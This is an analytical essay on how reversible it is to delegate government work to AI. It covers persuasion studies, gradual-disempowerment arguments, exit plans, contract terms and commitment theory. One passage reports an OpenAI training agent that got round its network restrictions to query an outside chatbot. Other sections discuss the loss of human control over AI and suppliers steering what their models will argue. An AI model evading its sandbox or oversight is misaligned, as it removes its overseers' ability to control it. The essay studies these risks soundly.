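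The debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by another 4.6 points. Eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have said in their place, did not clearly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally its replies were 294 words long and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

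The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it made more checkable claims. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

Most of the effect faded within five to ten months. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

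Suppose a fifth of the invented city's residents talk to an AI system that argues for keeping the delegate. By those figures, average support across the city would rise by about 2.6 points that day, but by the following year it would be only 0.4 points above where it started. The initial rise might decide a close vote held the same week, but it would not protect an arrangement for decades unless the conversations continued, as they could with a city assistant that residents use every day. Hackenburg and colleagues also think the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

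The council may be an easier target, because it takes only eleven votes to decide the matter. If councillors ask the delegate's own software how many applications it gets wrong, its answer can change G, the gain they expect from reversal, without anyone running a campaign. The experiments are weak evidence about this situation, because their participants were recruited online and had no staff to check the claims and no responsibility for the result.

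Opponents of the delegate could use persuasive AI too. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides have the best systems, the companies that build them can decide which positions their models will argue for. A supplier could benefit without lying, by having its models refuse requests to argue for ending AI contracts.

### Losing influence by degrees

Some researchers think AI could even leave people unable to reverse any delegation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people control them directly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't work without people. If AI takes over the labour and thinking, the second reason disappears, and people may still vote and buy things but have less influence by doing so.

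A council that wants to cut supplements unfairly now needs caseworkers to carry out the order, and some may protest, leak it to a newspaper or resign. If software makes the decisions, the cut takes effect as soon as someone changes a setting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such losses of human influence would also reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. They conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

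In the accounting used here, this is a problem with G, because the deciders could leave residents' interests out of it once no one needed residents' work, taxes or consent. Reversal would then fail even if it were easy to carry out.

The British crown is a useful comparison because its formal authority has outlasted the power behind it. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he has no say in how the government spends them. Kings lost that power partly by quiet delegation, but it also took a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, so the crown is a poor example of a loss that nobody resisted.

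Dependence alone would not make such a loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as a loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. By that definition, a city that must spend fifteen years rebuilding its housing office has not been permanently disempowered, though its delegation is badly entrenched. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, makes a similar distinction. It treats deference to a chatbot as harmful only when it leads to outcomes such as distorted beliefs, and it treats what Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, which might keep some human skills in use for longer.

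*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Subramanyam Sahoo, 2026) describes a more detailed sequence, set around 2049. In this scenario, people delegate more because they are less efficient than advanced AI. Their abilities then waste away, which makes resistance steadily harder until the process cannot be reversed. The sequence combines capacity loss with increasing returns, and each step is plausible, but the scenario is hypothetical.

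Critics have challenged the argument on several grounds. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls its economic part "unconvincing as stated" and considers gradual disempowerment less worrying than AI systems that seek power or people who use AI to stage a coup. One reason for doubt is that people whose labour had lost its value could still own shares in AI companies or live on taxes the state collects from those companies. But both kinds of income depend on the state continuing to enforce ownership and distribute the tax revenue.

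Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, he argues, society slides towards disaster almost unopposed, whereas new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He is right that the scenario should include self-undermining feedback, of which Robodebt is a recent case. But his examples don't show that resistance leads to reversal. He concedes that those protests often had little lasting effect, and he also expects lock-in, for which he cites Pierson.

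The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, by a writer who admits to being new to the field, questions the assumption that people's skills were healthy before AI. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, mostly before AI chatbots could have had any effect. If skills were already declining, a researcher who measures capacity loss by comparing people before and after a delegation could blame the software for a fall that would have happened anyway.

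### What Barnett rates as reversible

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. In an analysis from August 2026, he asks whether governments could still restrain that development if they later decided they had to. He lists fifteen ways they could lose that option, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

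Barnett considers society's dependence on AI, together with public support for it, among the harder developments to reverse. As the economy, armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, the most visible harms from restricting it will grow, and investors who have paid for data centres on the assumption of continued progress will resist. He adds that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, even though he expects it to grow. This fits the case of American student lenders, who lost their fees after one financial crisis. But he also thinks company influence makes the effects of dependence worse, so if politicians wait too long to limit the companies, society's dependence on AI could already be hard to reverse.

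His question is different from the council's. The regime he proposes would let people go on using existing AI systems, because this makes restraint easier. A country could stop training more powerful models and keep everything it already relied on, but reversing a delegation means giving up something people rely on. His "difficult" may therefore understate how hard it would be for a whole society to stop using AI, though a single city has far less to undo. The ratings are also his own judgements, not measurements, and he says that nobody knows where the points of no return lie.

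### New models every few weeks

Investments in AI should be short-lived because better models come out so quickly. Pension schemes and central banks have not had to compete with improved versions of themselves within weeks. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 7 September by a company that scores AI models, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as joint leaders with 53 points. Both had come out that month. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led the index with 58.

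Models stay in the lead so briefly that few customers can become deeply attached to one, and software that works with several models makes it easy to switch. Several federal agencies found switching easy when they dropped Claude. But changing suppliers does not bring back the caseworkers an agency has replaced with AI.

Competition among suppliers may even make reversal less likely. In the earlier example, the council would save money by returning to caseworkers if the delegate charged more than 1.2 million a year. A lone supplier might eventually raise its price above that level and lead the council to switch back. With five suppliers competing, the price may stay near 1 million or fall, so the council has no financial reason to switch back, and its ability to do the work itself continues to decline. Competition also lets the council replace a company whose software keeps failing within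 a month, avoiding a crisis that might have led to a serious debate about whether to use software at all.

Turnover does help in one respect, because each change of model gives the council a chance to reconsider the arrangement, as a worn-out data link would. But the council would have to treat the change as a real decision, and it may never be able to if the supplier updates its software automatically.

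### Shallow use

Much of today's use of AI probably creates little dependence. According to the census figures, nearly four in five American firms do not use it. McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 per cent while the use of agents spread. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. A company that uses AI without changing its staff or how it works can easily stop.

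This is good evidence about the present but a poor guide to what comes next. Use was also shallow at Anthropic in early 2025. In the formula's terms, we may be in the first year or two of a curve, when it is hard to tell a weak arrangement from a strong one.

AI also has an advantage over some older delegates because people can do the same job alongside it. A country can have only one official interest rate at a time, but a caseworker and a program can both decide the same application, and someone can compare their answers. A city that did this regularly would keep its skills and notice the program's mistakes. But whether a government keeps people working alongside the program depends more on its budget than on the technology, because councils often delegate to save on staff. In the scenario that alarmed participants in the Wuttke experiment, the government had already laid off its experts.

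### OpenAI holds back its own models

In September 2026 OpenAI showed that it could stop using some of its own systems. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in one of the company's training runs got round its network restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

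This counts against the idea that commercial pressure makes any retreat impossible, since OpenAI stopped within days despite strong reasons to continue. Still, it was an easy case. One company could decide alone, and nobody outside it had relied on the unreleased model. OpenAI was also not handing the work back to people for good, since it said it would resume training once it had better safeguards.

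A pause of this kind could alarm a city that relied on such a model, because the supplier would have ended the service overnight for its own reasons, without any decision by the council. If the city still had caseworkers, they could continue the work by hand. Otherwise it would have to find another supplier quickly, and the easiest course would be to delegate again.

### Four arrangements side by side

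The table compares AI with three older arrangements. It separates everyday use of AI, for which there are some figures, from its use in public decisions, for which there are hardly any.

| Arrangement | Time to wide reach | Who depends on it | Cost of exit | Attempted reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | About 25 years until most older Americans drew it | Pensioners, for whom it is on average over half of income | One generation might have to pay twice | Reagan's larger cuts failed; smaller ones passed in 1983 |
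| Federal Reserve | Nationwide from its opening in 1914 | Banks, borrowers and holders of dollar debt | Untested; Turkey's currency fell by up to 15% in a day after a similar dispute | None completed; two earlier national banks lapsed in 1811 and 1836 |
| EU powers | Decades; the equal-pay article had little force for almost 20 years | Companies, citizens living abroad, governments | For Britain, £35–39 billion and perhaps 4% of productivity | Britain left in 2020 |
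| AI in everyday use | Under 4 years to hundreds of millions of weekly users (measured) | Users and suppliers (inferred) | About six months planned for one supplier (measured only as a deadline); unknown for AI as a whole | Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which lasted weeks |
| AI in public decisions | Unknown | Claimants, officials and suppliers (inferred) | Low while staff remain, high afterwards (inferred) | Robodebt and SyRI, both simpler systems that ended after court cases |

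Of the AI entries, only the one for reach rests on a solid measurement, and wide reach does not guarantee that an institution will last, as the two early American national banks showed. A comparison with Social Security can also make AI look weaker than it is, since the pension has had ninety years to gather defenders and AI chatbots have had four.

The figures for exit also measure different things, since Britain's 4 per cent is a forecast and the six months were a deadline, so we can't use them to say that one arrangement is stronger. The table supports the judgement that AI has spread faster than the older arrangements did, but we can still only infer how strongly it is entrenched.

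### Measuring the feedback

No study yet seems to have measured the whole loop for AI, from delegation to greater dependence to a later decision not to reverse the delegation. The persuasion experiments, the colonoscopy trials and the Wuttke survey each cover part of it, and the survey found people turning against dependence, which would weaken the loop. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say that even the erosion of human decision-making has no widely accepted measures. They propose a model that uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, to represent how coalitions of decision-makers can gain or lose the power to settle an outcome.

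A direct test would need cities that delegate the same task at different dates. Each year, researchers would estimate how much money and time each city would need to take the work back and, separately, how much political opposition it would face. They would also need cities that became unhappy with their delegate. Only from those cities could they learn whether the difficulty of taking the work back keeps a council from acting, since satisfied cities would keep delegating even if it were easy to stop.

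Such a study would have to be large. If AI affects people's political attitudes and behaviour about as much as the average policy in Larsen's review (0.13 standard deviations), researchers would need roughly 930 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. This assumes that people respond independently. But residents of the same city share a council, a delegate and a local newspaper, so the number of cities would matter more than the number of residents. Few cities have yet handed over whole decisions to AI for long enough to be studied.

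## How to keep a delegation revocable, and what that costs

### When a power to revoke stops being control

The invented council can lose control of its delegate even if its exit clause never changes. People control an arrangement only if they can end it when it stops serving them, and they can't do that if ending it would cause greater losses than they could tolerate.

It makes more sense to define "tolerate" by how badly the delegate could behave before the council got rid of it. If the word meant only that a reversal would do more harm than good, a council would lose control whenever it found a good delegate. In the earlier accounting, if the switching and political costs (S and P) add up to 3, the council will put up with any harm it values at less than 3, and if they add up to 8, any harm below 8. On this view, control shrinks gradually as these costs rise. For practical purposes it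 has gone when the council would put up with harm that no government should accept, such as false debt demands to hundreds of thousands of people.

Suppose a country of 10 million people has handed its benefit decisions and payments to an AI system. Two million people receive 800 a month on average. Parliament can end the arrangement by a simple majority, but payments would stop for a year while the state rebuilt its own offices, costing recipients 19.2 billion.

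The people do not control the system just because they could vote to end it, any more than a colony controlled its rulers because it could have revolted. Eight in ten people draw no benefits, so a majority could end the arrangement tomorrow, and nations have suffered worse to govern themselves. But that would be control by only some of the people, and it would do terrible harm to the two million who do draw benefits. A decent government would hardly ever do it, and the supplier would know this. The power to revoke would then no longer give the supplier a reason to be careful, and much of the power's value lies in giving that reason even when nobody uses it.

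The missing year of payments is a design fault, though. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on software agents that act inside people's online accounts, argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account. A state could likewise separate the payments from whoever decides on them. If it kept its own up-to-date list of recipients, it could go on paying last month's amounts while officials took over the decisions. If 5 per cent of that money went to the wrong people over the year, the error would be 0.96 billion, a twentieth of the original loss.

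Somebody would still have to assess new applicants, and the errors would grow over time. American states did something similar during the pandemic, when Congress gave them extra money to keep people enrolled in Medicaid without the usual checks. Payments continued for three years, but enrolment in Medicaid and its sister programme for children rose by more than 20 million, partly because hardly anyone left.

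Reversing a delegation takes more than money. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on control over AI, imagines two hospitals that cannot reliably change course. In one, an oversight committee can suspend a system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. The other could easily switch systems, but nobody there has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that delegation need not disempower people who keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

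Tran regards a contractual right to terminate as weak evidence that an exit is feasible. A tested migration, a funded plan for continuing the service and staff who still have the expertise are better evidence. Feasibility also depends on the time and money available and on what service people would accept. A claim that the council can leave is therefore too vague to check unless it states these limits, for example that the council can return the decisions to its own staff within six months, for under 2 million, with no household waiting more than four weeks.

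With AI agents, a legal revocation might also fail to take effect in practice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contract scheme in which withdrawing an agent's authority also cancels the credentials of every sub-agent it has passed work to. Other parties to the scheme would refuse a copy that had no credentials, so the revocation would not depend on the agent's cooperation. This would help, but the city could still have nobody deciding applications within hours of voiding the software's authority. The same work cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that ending an agent may be impractical where doing so would cause large economic losses.

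*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions could not rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. Rebuilding would still be physically possible, but it would take so much money for so long that no institution would choose it over a more efficient AI system. The paper gives no figure for the threshold, which would move as AI improved. Applying it would also require the earlier test for entrenchment, because a council that declines to rebuild an office may just be satisfied with the AI system.

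### Staff who still do the work

The most direct way to keep switching costs down is to keep some caseworkers deciding applications without the software. Suppose this costs the city an extra 0.1 million a year but keeps the cost of reopening the housing office at 1.5 million instead of 3 million. Over ten years the team costs 1 million, and it saves 1.5 million if the city gives up the software. On those figures alone, the team is worth keeping only if the chance of giving up the software is more than two in three, which few councils would expect.

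The team also keeps the price above which leaving would save money at 1.2 million a year or slightly less. Without the team, it would rise to 1.5 million. If a lone supplier would otherwise charge as much as it could, the team saves at least 0.3 million a year, three times the team's cost. If several suppliers were competing, the price would be low anyway and this saving would mostly disappear.

Caseworkers can also find the software's mistakes. Suppose they decide 400 randomly chosen applications a year without seeing its answers. If the software wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants, they should find about 8 wrong refusals. If the rate doubles, they should find about 16, and a count that high would occur less than one year in a hundred if the rate had stayed at 2 per cent.

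One person could probably do that checking in a few months, so the remedy is likely to fail when a council looking for savings keeps one caseworker to monitor the software and dismisses the others. The council would then lack the twenty caseworkers it needs to reopen the office. The remaining staff may also start asking a chatbot for the answers. The colonoscopy studies are only weak evidence that part-time practice preserves skill.

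A tested fallback is easier to keep when the task is simple. By 2006 most Dutch voters used voting machines. That year activists showed on television how somebody could tamper with them, and by 2008 the government had returned the whole country to paper and pencil. Voters and polling staff needed little training to vote and count on paper. Assessing a self-employed applicant's income takes rarer skills, so a city that uses software for this would have to practice working without it. It could, for example, switch the software off for one week a year and let caseworkers decide every application. The delays would annoy people, but the city would learn how many more caseworkers it needed.

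### Exit plans and contract terms

Banks have the most detailed rules on leaving a supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for computer services that support critical or important functions. Firms must be able to leave a provider without disrupting their business or harming service to clients, and their plans must cover moving the work to another provider or taking it back in-house. Contracts must include a transition period during which the old provider keeps working. A firm must also be able to end a contract if the arrangement prevents its regulator from supervising the firm properly.

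The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) also requires a documented exit plan for each such contract. The plan must be realistic and based on plausible scenarios, and the firm must review and test it periodically. Firms must also keep enough skill to oversee the provider, which is a lower standard than being able to do the provider's work, much as one caseworker can monitor the software but not replace it.

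Most banks could not easily have met these rules before they applied. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) summarises registers that large banks submitted to it, with data for the end of 2023. Of the critical functions that banks had given to outside companies, 82 per cent were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Of those, 95 per cent were also difficult or impossible to take back. About 78 per cent of these functions (0.82 × 0.95) were therefore difficult or impossible both to move and to take back. The banks did the rating themselves, so some may have overstated the difficulty, and others may have understated it out of embarrassment.

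Some banks doubted that an exit would always be available. A draft ECB guide on cloud services mentioned the challenge of finding another provider "if an exit is required". GBIC (2024), which represents Germany's banking associations, asked the ECB to change this to "if an exit is required and possible".

An exit plan can fail even if a bank has tested it. Half of the banks' spending on critical outsourcing goes to 30 providers, so if one of the largest failed, many banks might turn to the same few alternatives on the same day. DORA also allows a firm to plan to move the work to another provider instead of to its own staff, so a bank could comply for decades while losing any ability to do the work itself.

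The American government's rules for buying AI are looser. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), applies to new contracts and renewals from the end of September 2025. It directs agencies to include protections against vendor lock-in, such as the transfer of knowledge and data, rights to code produced under the contract and transparent prices. Agencies must also be able to test a system on data that the supplier can't see, which makes it harder for a system to do well only on the test. The memorandum encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore an earlier version if a new one performs worse.

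OMB also wants agencies, "where practicable", to set criteria for ending the use of a system. It lists changes in cost, needs, supplier requirements and performance as possible reasons to reconsider, but not the loss of staff who could do the work without AI. The stated purpose of the lock-in terms is to keep changes of supplier affordable. They would help a city in a dispute like the one over Claude, but would be much less help to a city trying to bring back its caseworkers.

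The memorandum does not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies or AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. It also leaves out common commercial software with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency could therefore come to depend on AI through an update to software it bought years ago, without signing a contract that would have made anyone consider how to stop using it.

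The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to leave. Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services* reproduces the rule that providers must remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles, whether the customer moves to a competitor or to its own computers. According to *The New Switching Regime*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, customers need give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, after which the customer has at least another 30 to retrieve any remaining data. Under the Act as passed, switching fees end in January 2027.

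This lowers one part of S, the cost of getting the files back. But a quick exit could be a problem for a city returning to caseworkers, because three months is too short to hire and train an office's staff. DORA's transition period fits this case better, because its length must suit the complexity of the service.

### Making reversal easier to vote for

Lowering the political cost takes different tools, such as an expiry date, which means that the side that wants to keep the delegation needs a majority. Suppose 9 of the 21 councillors want to end the delegation, 9 want to keep it and 3 stay away. Under the exit clause, ending it takes 11 votes, so the delegation continues. If the ordinance instead expires after five years and renewal takes 11 votes, the delegation ends. The Bank of the United States and the American child payments of 2021 both ended because they expired without being renewed.

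Many expiring laws are still renewed. Congress has extended the federal flood insurance programme more than thirty times since 2017, often for only weeks or months, without agreeing on how to reform it. Of the 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire, Congress made 14 permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020 after a political dispute over their renewal. These are prominent American cases and may not be typical of expiring laws elsewhere.

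Texas does better by attaching a serious review to the expiry date. A commission examines each agency, usually every twelve years, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies this way and merged about 50 others. Such reviews take a lot of work, though, and of the roughly three dozen states that passed such laws from 1976 onwards, about a third later repealed or suspended them.

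An expiry date can also backfire if the switching cost is high. If the council has no caseworkers left, nobody could decide applications once the delegation lapsed, so the council will renew on almost any terms. A supplier that knows this can raise its price shortly before the vote. Congress let the charter of the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, lapse in 2015 and renewed it within about five months, but applicants for a rent supplement can't wait that long. An expiry clause therefore needs a working office to fall back on, or at least an interim rule that keeps existing payments going.

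Repeated renewals may also make people too comfortable. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* predicts "legitimacy laundering", in which registers for contesting AI decisions reassure the public and so allow institutions to delegate even more. A five-yearly review that always approved the software could have the same effect, which is a reason to publish what the reviewers found and what would have changed their minds.

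The council could also adopt the system in stages, starting with one district, comparing it with the others for two years and then deciding about the rest. The remaining districts would keep their caseworkers, and a failure would affect fewer people. Among the forty housing offices, any one office could gain by leaving on its own until more than thirty had joined, so stopping at thirty would have kept it worthwhile for an office to leave.

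Introducing a system in stages helps only if the authority preserves the old one in the meantime. Britain introduced Universal Credit, a single payment replacing six older benefits, gradually from 2013. In 2018 the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog, concluded in *Rolling out Universal Credit* that there was no practical alternative to continuing, although only about a tenth of the expected claimants had joined. The department running it had already reorganised its jobcentres around the new benefit. Universal Credit was not a delegation, but a city could make the same mistake by dismissing all its caseworkers when the first district switched to the software.

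A government can also pay the people who would lose from the change. In 2004 Congress ended a system of tobacco quotas dating from the 1930s by paying quota owners and growers roughly $10 billion over ten years, which it collected from tobacco companies. Farmers who would have fought a simple repeal mostly accepted the buyout. Paying people after the decision seems safer than promising compensation in advance, because a promise encourages them to invest too much in the arrangement. But a buyout may lead others to expect one too, and it moves money from P to S without necessarily lowering the total.

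The council could also limit lobbying by the delegate. American law has barred federal contractors from donating to federal election campaigns since 1940, and courts have upheld the ban. But executives can still give their own money, as OpenAI's president did by backing Leading the Future. An AI delegate also needs a rule about what it tells people. The city could bar its housing software from arguing for its own renewal and have someone else publish the error rates. The drawback of such a rule is that whoever does the work often knows the most about it, as the officials who defended Social Security in the 1940s did.

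### Telling people that it may end

Reversal will be fairer, and probably easier to defend in court, if the city says from the start that the delegation may end. Approval letters could state that the city may change who decides, and that an approval holds until a fixed date regardless. Such a notice weakens later reliance claims, but people tend to ignore standard wording, especially if the city never acts on it. The yearly week without software would remind them much more clearly.

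Notice that a delegation may end discourages people from building their plans around the delegate, but some of those plans would have been useful. A lettings company told that the software might be withdrawn next year may not build a link to it that would have found tenants homes more quickly. The supplier may also charge more or invest less if it expects a short contract.

### Delegations that work because they are hard to undo

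For some delegations, an easy exit would defeat the purpose. The standard case comes from the economics of inflation, in work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) and by Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983). In a simplified version, a government's loss is

L = π²/2 − 4(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. Inflation is harmful, but it briefly raises employment when it is higher than people expected. If everyone expects zero, the government does best by choosing 4, which does 8 in harm and adds 16 in jobs, a net gain of 8. People learn to expect 4, so inflation is still 4 but no longer raises employment. The government then loses 8, whereas it would have lost nothing by keeping inflation at zero.

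Now suppose the government hands control of interest rates to a central bank that wants zero inflation. If overriding the bank costs the government less than 8, nobody believes it will resist the temptation. The delegation works only if the cost is more than 8, because people then believe the government will leave the bank alone, and everyone is better off.

The economist Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government does best with a central bank it can override at some limited cost, so the argument doesn't support making that cost as high as possible. If the cost is 10, the government resists a temptation worth 8 but can still step in during an emergency when doing so is worth 20. Similarly, the British Treasury can give the Bank of England instructions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but Parliament has to approve them and they lapse after three months. No government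 has used the power.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation after the 1950s, with no obvious loss of growth or jobs. Adam Posen replied that the same countries had powerful banking industries that disliked inflation, which could explain both the independence and the low inflation. The theory is better at explaining why governments might want to limit their own power than at proving that legal independence lowers inflation.

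Entrenchment has also protected people. Social Security might have suffered much deeper cuts in the 1980s without the defenders it had gained. Asterisk's essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that technical expertise and oversight in American AI policy should have a basis in statute, because a president can cancel an executive order within days of taking office. The essay acknowledges that spreading authority widely can also slow down a future government with good plans. A statute doesn't guarantee that an institution will last, as one of the essay's examples shows. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent advice, then cut off its funding in 1995.

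But people usually need the payment or the right protected, and a legislature can make those hard to cut while keeping the delegate easy to replace. Parliament could require two-thirds of its members to lower a pension and only a simple majority to change who calculates it. The central bank argument also justifies only a barrier that lawmakers choose openly, for a stated reason, so it doesn't apply to a city that can't take back a delegation because its caseworkers have retired.

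### Which uses of AI could claim this defence

The defence of making a delegation hard to revoke applies to AI only if officials would otherwise gain in the short run by breaking a promise that is valuable because people believe it. Most current uses don't meet this condition. Nobody benefits from a council being unable to stop using software that drafts letters or writes code. The defence also fails for software used for rent supplements, because an independent appeal body could prevent favouritism without making the software hard to replace.

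Choosing which companies the tax office audits is a better candidate, because ministers may want to spare their friends. So is a system that two rival states use to check each other's compliance with a treaty, because either state would like to switch it off when it found something awkward.

In the most extreme case, a state could hand nuclear retaliation to a machine because nobody could call it off, which would make the state's threat more believable. The logic is the same as for a central bank, but nobody could undo a retaliation launched on a false alarm. A barrier to reversal makes sense only where people can survive the delegate's mistakes long enough to correct them.

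The people overseeing a delegation also have to be able to see its mistakes. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to central banks and regulators works because legislatures and voters can monitor them, judge their performance and revoke their authority. An AI system far more capable than its overseers might understand them much better than they understand it. Anyone can compare monthly inflation figures with a central bank's target, but few AI decisions have such a simple public measure.

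A system also can't be relied on to keep a commitment if its supplier changes the system every few weeks. The defence fits best where the model stays fixed, outsiders can inspect it and a law sets out who may override it and how. For choosing audits, a published formula and a public lottery might work just as well, and anyone could check them by hand.
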